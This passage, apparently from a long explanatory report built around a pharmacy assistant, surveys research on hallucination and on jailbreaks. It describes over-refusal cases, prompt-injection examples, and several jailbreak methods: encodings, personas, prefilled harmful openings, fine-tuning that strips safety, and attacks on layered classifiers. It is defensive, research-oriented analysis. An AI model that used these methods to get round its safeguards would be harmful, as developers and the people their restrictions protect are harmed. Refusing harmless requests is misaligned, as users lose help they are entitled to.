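This experiment doesn't show that new scoring rules would produce models that hallucinate less, since nobody retrained a model on them. Their effect would depend on how strongly benchmark scores guide development. The scores plausibly do guide it, but developers also have commercial reasons to avoid false answers, even if benchmarks don't reward this. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers in their questions. A model that responds well to stated penalties might therefore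 still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several theorems seem to show that no model can ever stop hallucinating. The best-known is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), which assumes that every question has exactly one correct output and counts a model as hallucinating if it gets any question wrong.

The proof is a diagonal argument, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of all the models, each at every stage of its training, and a list of all the questions. It then defines the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's output, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the outputs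 of all the earlier models on the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

Xu and colleagues' theorem covers any collection of models that a computer program could list. This includes all models that run in polynomial time and therefore, by their account, all current ones. Another version covers any single computable model, whatever its design or training data. But the proof works by defining the correct answers to contradict the models' outputs, whereas the correct interval between paracetamol doses doesn't depend on what any model outputs. The theorem shows that each model would fail in some possible world, but it doesn't show that the model must fail on a pharmacy's questions in this one.

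In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but dispute its importance. They even prove a stronger version, in which a single set of correct answers makes every model hallucinate. But an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. For example, a model that failed only on questions over a million characters long would fail on infinitely many, and hardly anyone would notice. They prove that with enough good training data, and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be, a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. No developer can be sure of having enough such data, but the result means that the diagonal argument can't explain why a real assistant gets things wrong.

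A model can also avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues' preprint describes a system that answers from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues' definition would count most of its abstentions as errors, because "I don't know" isn't the one correct output. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) proves a similar theorem for any listable sequence of probabilistic language models, and illustrates it with a request for a grammatical sentence that the model can't generate. Any grammatical sentence the model produces contradicts the request, and silence or refusal counts as failing the task. It may be reasonable to count refusal as failure, but when the assistant refers a customer to a pharmacist, it hasn't given the customer false information.

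Another group of theorems concerns breadth. Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied a learner that sees only valid examples from an unknown language and must produce new ones without correction. They found an algorithm that eventually succeeds for any countable list of candidate languages, but it does so by producing a smaller and smaller part of what it could validly say. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a learner can avoid this narrowing. Under their strict definition of breadth, a model must eventually be able to generate every valid string it hasn't seen. They showed that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or miss some valid ones.

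*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) extends this work to learners that may keep making errors at some rate. For every combination of error rate and breadth, there is a collection of languages on which a learner can achieve that combination but no better. It is not yet known when a learner can gain breadth by accepting more errors.

These results cover learners that receive only positive examples, so they describe pretraining better than post-training, where developers correct mistakes. They also don't rule out a model that produces only valid statements, as long as its range is narrow. Breadth matters less for a pharmacy assistant, which needs only a few accurate sentences about the customer's question, than for a system that drafts stories or research ideas.

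Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the requirement of calibration. Their innovation rate is the probability that a model outputs a statement that isn't in its training data. They write it as $g(U)$, where $U$ is the set of unseen statements, and write the hallucination rate as $g(H)$. If at most $K$ statements are true, then for any $\eta$ between $K/|U|$ and 1, with probability at least $1 - \eta$,

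$$g(H) \;\ge\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right)$$

Suppose there are a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones. Then, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false. The proof assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so each new statement is almost certainly false when so few of them are true.

The theorem covers any model, calibrated or not, that generates text without varying prompts in a world that fits the theorem's assumption. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but not for "2,317 + 4,102 = 6,419", which a model may never have seen and can still get right because addition follows a pattern. Das and Srivastava show that a looser version of the assumption gives a similar result with a weaker bound. They also tested the idea on customer reviews, using simple models that predict each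 word from the few words before it. Innovation and hallucination rates stayed close together, but "hallucination" there meant text that a human or AI judge didn't accept as a review, so the test provides little evidence about false facts in modern assistants. They add that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination even if the model keeps producing new statements.

So none of these theorems shows that a post-trained assistant must hallucinate on the questions people ask it if it is allowed to abstain. But avoiding every error could make an assistant much less useful. The calculator and database would be a poor product, and a useful assistant has to say things that nobody has written before.

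### What happens inside the model

A model can abstain at the right moments only if something inside it separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. Researchers have found such signals in models' features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to some concept or kind of content. According to Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Ferrando and co-authors found features in Google's Gemma 2 that mark known entities and suppress refusals. Lindsey and co-authors confirmed the effect in Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 in 2025 and traced further steps of the mechanism.

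This suggests that a model can hallucinate when a name is familiar enough to activate the "known" features, which can suppress the refusal even though the model lacks the particular fact. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite both earlier studies for the finding that such misfires produce hallucinations, then ask why a model still answers despite the warning signs.

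One study tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no known answer and on passages that lacked the answer. Just before each model generated its first token, the researchers took the score of the likeliest token that would begin an answer and subtracted the score of the likeliest token that would begin an abstention. The sign of this difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the difference was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time on average. But it was still positive, meaning the answer token scored higher, on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

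The team then located the components of each model that mattered most to the choice between answering and abstaining, typically about 5% of the total. Components that favour answering tend to act in the earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. A small separate program that read the activity of these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did, which suggests that much of a model's information about what it can't answer never reaches its output.

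Kazei's results are less encouraging. He tested three even smaller models on 784 questions, including some about obscure facts that were probably in their training data, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. The model he examined most closely, Qwen3-1.7B, got about two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong and refused none of them. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions include a year. The model seems to have learned to refuse questions that look too recent, rather than to detect when it lacks the answer.

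Pushing the model's internal state in a "refusal" direction made every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third continued as one, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the same opening words worked equally well. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the reply begins, not the knowledge behind it. He also found no single feature for making things up, which fits the idea that the model answers by default.

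Post-training may account for some of the differences between models. Kazei found a much stronger internal signal of whether an answer would be correct in Llama 3.2 3B than in the Qwen3 and Gemma models. Llama 3's post-training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. A comparison of three models can't establish the cause, but the result is what one would expect if rewarding abstention works. Most of this evidence comes from small models, and it doesn't settle whether such signals are good enough to catch hallucinations in practice.

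### What retrieval and reasoning change

When the paracetamol leaflet is in the context, the model only has to copy a number from it. Copying from a document is a very common pattern in training data, so the singleton argument mostly no longer applies. Supplying the leaflet is probably the biggest improvement the pharmacy chain can make for questions that a leaflet answers.

According to the 2025 preprint, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when a search doesn't produce a confident answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested roughly this case in two of the three benchmarks they used, where the supplied passage doesn't contain the answer. The pharmacy equivalent is a search that returns the leaflet for a different medicine. The assistant should notice that the answer is missing, but the models in that study often didn't.

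Reasoning helps when the answer follows from information the model already has. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter in its chain of thought and correctly counted one D. Reasoning can also help a model notice a contradiction or work out a daily maximum from a single dose. But it can't supply a birthday that the training text never mentioned. All four models in the SimpleQA experiment were reasoning models, and even the most accurate, Gemini 3 Pro, got about 28% of the questions wrong without the consistency check.

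## What a jailbreak is and why safety training can fail

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a user's message might get the pharmacy assistant to explain how to obtain a controlled drug without a prescription.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, turned this idea into a test. They took a request that the model refused and sent a modified version of it. They counted the attack as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer to the original request, and didn't grade the answer for accuracy. NIST (2025) instead defines a jailbreak by its purpose, as an attack by the user meant to get around restrictions on a model's output.

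Jailbreaks also differ in how much they give the attacker. Davies (2025) discusses this in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about how he and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute attack models to test them. He distinguishes a single toxic reply from a universal jailbreak, which works repeatedly, so a user can get accurate help through all the exchanges that a harmful project needs.

### Who is attacking whom

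In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's or operator's restrictions. This differs from a prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the user is often the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to screen job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it, so the recruiter gets a bad recommendation.

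A language model receives everything as one stream of tokens, whoever wrote it, so it can't keep commands and data strictly apart as a database can. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection.

The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection is not settled. In a January 2024 post, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the software developer Simon Willison complained that an earlier edition of NIST's report had wrongly classed jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks", but still uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where a user's instructions override the operator's. Jailbreaking and prompt injection can also overlap, because hidden instructions in a document can use the same techniques as a jailbreak.

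The table sets jailbreaks beside four other events that people sometimes confuse with them.

| Event | Example | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A customer words a request so that the assistant gives help it should refuse | The user defeats a restriction |
| Prompt injection | A supplier hides text in a leaflet that makes the assistant recommend its brand | A third party attacks, and the customer may suffer |
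| Misuse that the model never refused | A customer has the assistant write a polite complaint and uses it to get a dishonest refund | There was no restriction to defeat |
| Accidental lapse | The assistant nearly always refuses a plainly worded request, but answers it once | The user did nothing to get round the refusal |
| Altered weights | Someone downloads an open model and retrains it to stop refusing | The attacker changes the model, not the input |

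Lapses happen because the program draws tokens at random and no training is perfect. As a control, Wei and colleagues sent 32 undisguised harmful requests to GPT-4, which answered one (about 3%). A user who keeps resending a request in the hope of a lapse is attacking the model, but a definition of jailbreaking that requires a modified request would not count this.

Attacks that alter a model's weights require different defences. The pharmacy chain can put filters around the model it rents, and its customers can't remove them, but a person with their own copy of an open model can run it without filters.

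### Three hard cases

Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a pharmacist poisons a colleague. A scene with no usable detail breaks no rule. If it includes a working method that the model would refuse to give directly, the model has given restricted help through fiction. NIST's definition may not count this as a jailbreak, because the novelist didn't mean to bypass the model's restrictions. A definition based on the result would count it, and that seems better for judging risk, since a reader could use the method whatever the novelist intended.

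A security professional might state her job and ask how a known weakness in some pharmacy software works, so that she can fix it. If the developer permits such help, the model should answer, and declining would be an over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. But a thief can send exactly the same message. If the developer permits the help only for professionals, the thief's false claim to be one is a jailbreak. The model can't tell his message from hers by reading it, so the operator would have to check the user's identity outside the chat, which is among the measures NIST lists.

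A user can also split a harmful request into parts that each look harmless. No single reply gives restricted help, but the whole conversation may contain the complete instructions that the developer meant to withhold. It makes sense to count this as a jailbreak because the developer was concerned about the complete set. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) suggests that models handle such cases badly because safety training had mostly used single topics and contained few multi-turn conversations. If the user spreads the parts across unconnected services, no operator sees enough to notice the harmful request.

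More refusals don't necessarily make an assistant safer. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examines how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, and notes that studies of refusal usually record whether a model complied, not how good its response was. A pharmacy assistant that refuses to talk to a customer who discloses such thoughts may fail that person badly, even though it hasn't complied with any harmful request.

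### When helpfulness and safety conflict

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, and researchers still use both. They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a message in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing an unlikely continuation.

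To test this, the team added instructions that restricted the wording of the reply, leaving little room for a refusal. GPT-4 then answered 25% of the 32 harmful requests. When the team reversed the instructions but kept the same format, it answered none. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues that a bigger model won't resolve the conflict between safety and the model's other goals, because the conflict comes from the training objective. The reinforcement learning used to train early assistants penalised the model for moving too far from its earlier predictions, so safety was always one consideration among several.

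This evidence is indirect, as the researchers acknowledge, because they couldn't inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. Their results also show that developers can settle the conflict in favour of safety for attacks they have foreseen. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and it resisted every role-play attack in the set. But it also refused a harmless request presented in the same way. Nor was the model safe overall, since for each of the 32 requests at least one of the 28 attacks worked.

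### Where safety training doesn't reach

The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more languages, formats and subjects than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on harmful requests they had converted into a text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, gave harmful answers to 3% of them, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't understand the request. GPT-4 was less safe on these requests because it could read the encoding, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of them.

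Developers respond by widening the safety training, but an attacker has to find only one gap, while the defender has to anticipate them all. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) treats this asymmetry as basic to the problem. Attackers can also combine methods. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that a model may resist several attacks separately and still fail when they are combined, because its safety training didn't cover the combination.

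A weakness of this explanation is that a harmful answer doesn't show whether the model failed to detect that the request was harmful or detected it and answered anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that these failures need opposite remedies. A model that missed the harm needs more or better safety data, while for one that detected it, developers need to repair the connection between detecting harm and refusing. Refusal rates can't distinguish the two failures, so researchers have looked inside the models.

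### Detecting harm without refusing

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a single direction, or pattern of internal activity, that largely controlled refusal. Suppressing it made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

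Later work complicates this result. When *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the suppression on another model, the model still refused 20% of harmful requests, down from 68%. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and co-authors, who found families of directions that can each produce refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, requests with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these categories typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

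Suppressing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but models still refused 30% to 50% of the time in categories unrelated to safety, such as incomplete questions. So declining a question that lacks necessary information seems to depend partly on different mechanisms from refusing a harmful request. In these models, a single direction is a good first approximation to safety refusals but doesn't adequately explain refusal in general.

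Stronger evidence supports the separation between detecting harm and refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, measured models' internal activity at two points in the input. At the last token of the user's request, the activity was similar across harmful requests, whether or not the model answered them. At the end of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later, the activity clustered by whether the model would refuse.

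The researchers then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing a model's internal state along the "harmfulness" direction changed its answer from no to yes. Pushing along the "refusal" direction usually left the answer at no, even though the same push makes a model refuse requests. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong, so the model answered even though it still represented the request as harmful.

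Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that this depends on the kind of attack. In Llama-3.1-8B, attacks that give the model a persona weakened the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Attacks that reword the request weakened the harmfulness signal instead, and attacks that disguise the request as program code weakened both. The harmfulness signal came back once the model began to write the harmful answer, though less strongly for the code attacks, and by then it was too late to change the reply.

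The team trained models so that the two signals would rise together, both while reading the request and over the first 32 tokens of the reply. The average attack success rate fell by more than a factor of four on each of their two main models, without an increase in over-refusal. This supports their diagnosis, but the method also trains the model on explicit refusals, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from linking the signals. The rewording attacks also don't fit the theory well, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was active, which means an active signal isn't always enough.

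### The first words of a reply

Refusals tend to begin in the same few ways. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argue that safety training can produce refusals by changing only these openings.

Their best evidence comes from models with no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because people who begin a sentence that way seldom go on to help. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the same words cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety-trained models often continued a harmful answer when their reply already contained the start of one, and the rate of harmful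 answers rose from near zero to over 50% as that start grew longer.

Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions token by token and found that the predictions differed most over the first few tokens of a reply. They call this shallow safety alignment. Part of the reason is that people don't normally write example answers that begin by helping with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is almost never trained to recover from one.

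Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. After "I'm sorry, but I", a base model can already predict much of the rest, so the later words teach it little. Suppose the model gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. At the start of safety training, the sensitivity of its predictions at that position to changes in the weights, $\nabla_\theta p$, then satisfies

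$$\lVert \nabla_\theta p \rVert < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $C$ is a constant that limits how strongly the weights can affect the model's raw scores for each token. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02, the limit is $0.2C$, and it shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more certain. The team shows that the training signal from these later positions shrinks in the same way.

Real text is less predictable than the theorem assumes. In their measurements, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, as the argument requires, but they consider values around 0.5 already high for ordinary language. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the limit is $C$, which constrains nothing. The theorem therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces shallow refusal to a training signal that weakens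 over the course of the reply.

Shallow refusal results from particular training methods, and developers can change it. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that start with harmful text and then turn to refusal, and the model often resisted attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did, averaged over three models.

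But depth may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues argue that at every point in a reply, a model tends to continue what it has started, so even a long refusal can turn into compliance if the text changes course. They want developers to train models to recover from harmful text wherever it appears. A model may already have some of the information it needs for this, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signals of harm grow stronger as a harmful reply gets longer.

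### What the model still knows

Safety training discourages harmful output but mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place. When the models studied by Arditi and colleagues lost their ability to refuse, they kept nearly all their other abilities and gave harmful answers without anyone teaching them the content. Qi and colleagues found that retraining a safety-trained model with just six updates to its weights raised the share of its answers that were harmful from 1.5% to 87.9%. Six updates are far too few to teach a model about 11 categories of harm, so most of what it wrote must have come from pretraining.

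The internal signal of harm also hardly changed when Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful requests. The retrained models still detected harm but no longer refused.

These harmful-answer rates probably overstate how often the models gave accurate harmful information, because an automatic judge decided whether each answer was harmful without testing whether its instructions worked. An attacker who can't recognise the false parts of an answer may get little help from it, although nobody should rely on hallucination as a safeguard.

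Developers could filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data or try to remove it from the trained model, which researchers call unlearning. NIST considers filtering promising but warns that it may make a model worse at generalising and at detecting harmful content. Researchers have also recovered information from models that had supposedly unlearned it. Much dangerous knowledge also has ordinary uses. The pharmacy assistant has to know which medicines are dangerous together so that it can warn customers, but the same facts would help a poisoner.

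### Why better reasoning isn't enough

A reasoning model can assess a request before it answers, which should help with requests whose harm is not obvious from their wording. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to do this. The effects of its safety training were spread over the written assessment and peaked near the point where the model commits to a decision, rather than being concentrated in the first few words of a refusal. A reasoning model can also assess a whole conversation, so it could catch a request that a user has split into parts.

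But the safety of the reply then depends on the assessment being right. *ShallowDefend* reports that overwriting the model's decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the decision inserted. An attacker who misleads the assessment, for instance with a false claim about their job, can still get a harmful answer, even though the model's reasoning may be sensible given what the user told it.

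Greater capability alone also hasn't made models much more robust. Davies compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance in an attack competition. More capable models did somewhat better, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.097$). He had heard people predict that smarter models would understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful help. By December 2025 he had seen no sign that better understanding was the main cause of improvement, and he credited deliberate investment in separate classifiers and extra training. The GPQA comparison isn't a controlled test of reasoning, because GPQA also measures knowledge and developers spend different amounts on safety.

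Greater capability can create new weaknesses, as it did when GPT-4 could understand the encoded requests. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter built on a weaker model may fail to understand a disguised request and let it through to a stronger model that understands and answers it.

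## What it means for safeguards to hold

Suppose the pharmacy chain writes 1,000 disguised requests for restricted help, and its assistant refuses 990 of them, a pass rate of 99%. If one of the ten disguises that worked also works for almost any other request, the safeguard does almost nothing to stop a customer who discovers it, who can get restricted help every day and tell other people how.

A pass rate on a fixed test set is an average over attacks that somebody chose in advance. An adaptive attacker notices what fails and tries something else, so what matters is the best attack that person can find. If $s(a)$ is the share of harmful requests on which attack $a$ succeeds, the two quantities are

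$$\text{fixed test: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a_i) \qquad\qquad \text{adaptive attacker: } \max_{a \in A(B)} s(a)$$

where $A(B)$ is the set of attacks that a person can find with a budget $B$ of money, time and skill. A system is robust if the second quantity stays low. The claim needs a budget attached, because with enough effort people have broken even well-defended models. By December 2025, Davies and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every model they had tried.

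Fixed tests are still useful for finding known weaknesses. In 2025 the benchmarking consortium MLCommons proposed measuring a "resilience gap", the change in a system's safety results when testers add widely known jailbreaks to their requests. A large gap shows that the developer has left known weaknesses unfixed. A small gap is weaker evidence that the safeguards hold, since a developer can train against a published attack without stopping the next one. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues overcame most of the published defences they examined by adapting their attacks to each defence.

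### Layers around the model

Providers of hosted models usually use several safeguards in sequence. When a pharmacy customer asks for restricted help, an input classifier can stop the message first. If it doesn't, the assistant may refuse, as it was trained to. An output classifier scores the text as the assistant writes it and can cut it off mid-sentence, which helps when the request looked innocent but the answer doesn't.

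Two slower safeguards work across conversations. Account monitoring looks for patterns, such as a customer whose requests were refused thirty times in one evening, and lets the operator suspend the account. Rapid repair fixes a vulnerability after someone finds it, for example by retraining the classifiers on the new attack.

Fixing a jailbreak can take weeks or not happen at all. The US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release on 9 June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. Users worldwide got the model back on 1 July, after the jailbreak had been addressed. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, worked unchanged on the new model, and that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98%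 to 100% of the time. Developers decide for themselves how fast to act on a reported jailbreak, as Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

Layered safeguards help most when they fail on different requests. If refusal training misses one harmful request in ten and the output classifier also misses one in ten, both miss one in a hundred, provided their failures are unrelated. An attacker looks for requests that get past both, so the true figure could be much closer to one in ten.

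A strong outer safeguard can also hide a weak inner one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model with different safeguards on. With the outer biology classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one benchmark, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them in the same setup. Variants with full production safeguards refused every request, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers.

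### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one such layer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a four-step process for training an input classifier and an output classifier from a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the constitution permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals.

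1. A model with no safety training wrote requests that covered every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and applied known jailbreak techniques to them, so that the classifiers would recognise the same content in other forms.
3. Another model invented further attacks.
4. The team fine-tuned language models on all this material, together with a pool of harmless requests to limit false alarms.

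After each token $t$, the output classifier estimates the probability $p_t$ that the whole answer will be harmful. If $p_t$ passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The team found that training worked better when $p_t$ was the highest estimate so far, because the system can't reverse a decision to stop.

Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team estimated that they spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One report seemed to, but the participant had benefited from a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier raised an alarm.

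That prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the team trained a second version. It blocked over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The abstract lists these modest increases next to the 3,000 hours of attacks, but those attacks were on the prototype, and the second version faced only automated tests.

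Later testing of the first-generation design found universal jailbreaks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced the weakness to the two classifiers judging the question and the answer separately. They replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust but needed 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to run it less often.

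Their final system starts with a linear probe, a simple formula that takes the model's internal activity and returns a score for harm. The model has already computed this activity, so the probe costs almost nothing. By the team's estimate for a mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, and even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

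$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes.

In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme | Computing cost, relative to first row | Real traffic refused |
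|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and hard to dispute, but the gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries occur at random, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none even if the final system were no better than the first.

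The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but the significance of that figure depends on who the attackers were. Bounty participants did not find a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The results for the final system come only from bounty testing.

A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards may still make the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks on the first-generation design cut Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. This loss of accuracy gives some protection against an attacker who needs correct instructions, though newer research suggests that the loss disappears as models become more capable.

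### Success rate, time and cost

Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, which depends heavily on how the answers are scored. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) scored the same answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in two ways. A program that searched for refusal phrases counted 40.8% of the attacks as successful, while a language model that assessed the content counted 18.4%. The program matched only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 refusals with curly apostrophes as successes.

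A low success rate per attempt can also mislead. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets help with biological weapons as 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.029)^{100} \approx 95\%$$

against GPT-6.2 Astra, and almost certainly against Gemini. Real attempts aren't independent, and account monitoring exists to stop people from making a hundred. One success is also much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak.

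The UK institute has measured how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about 10 minutes, using a public attack they already knew, while the second took them over seven hours. That roughly fortyfold improvement applies only to those two models. Among the latest models at the time, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Within one model, a universal jailbreak took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful content, because developers concentrate their defences on a few dangers.

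Davies calls time a rough metric. It depends on the speed of one skilled team, whose methods improve, so a model that takes seven hours to break today may take less next year even if it hasn't changed. Cost in money is easier to compare across models, but it depends on which attacks the tester prices. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them.

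### What it costs to break four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), published by FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates the price of jailbreaks. The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical content whose only plausible use is harmful, and half stated a harmful aim openly. The team then built 1,500 attacks by combining 67 known techniques. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced attacker designed the other 500.

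The team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it passed again, on all 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in that domain. An attempt counted as a success only if all three automatic scores showed that the answer was compliant, relevant and detailed enough. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, these scores wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe answers as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, so the counts below are probably too low.

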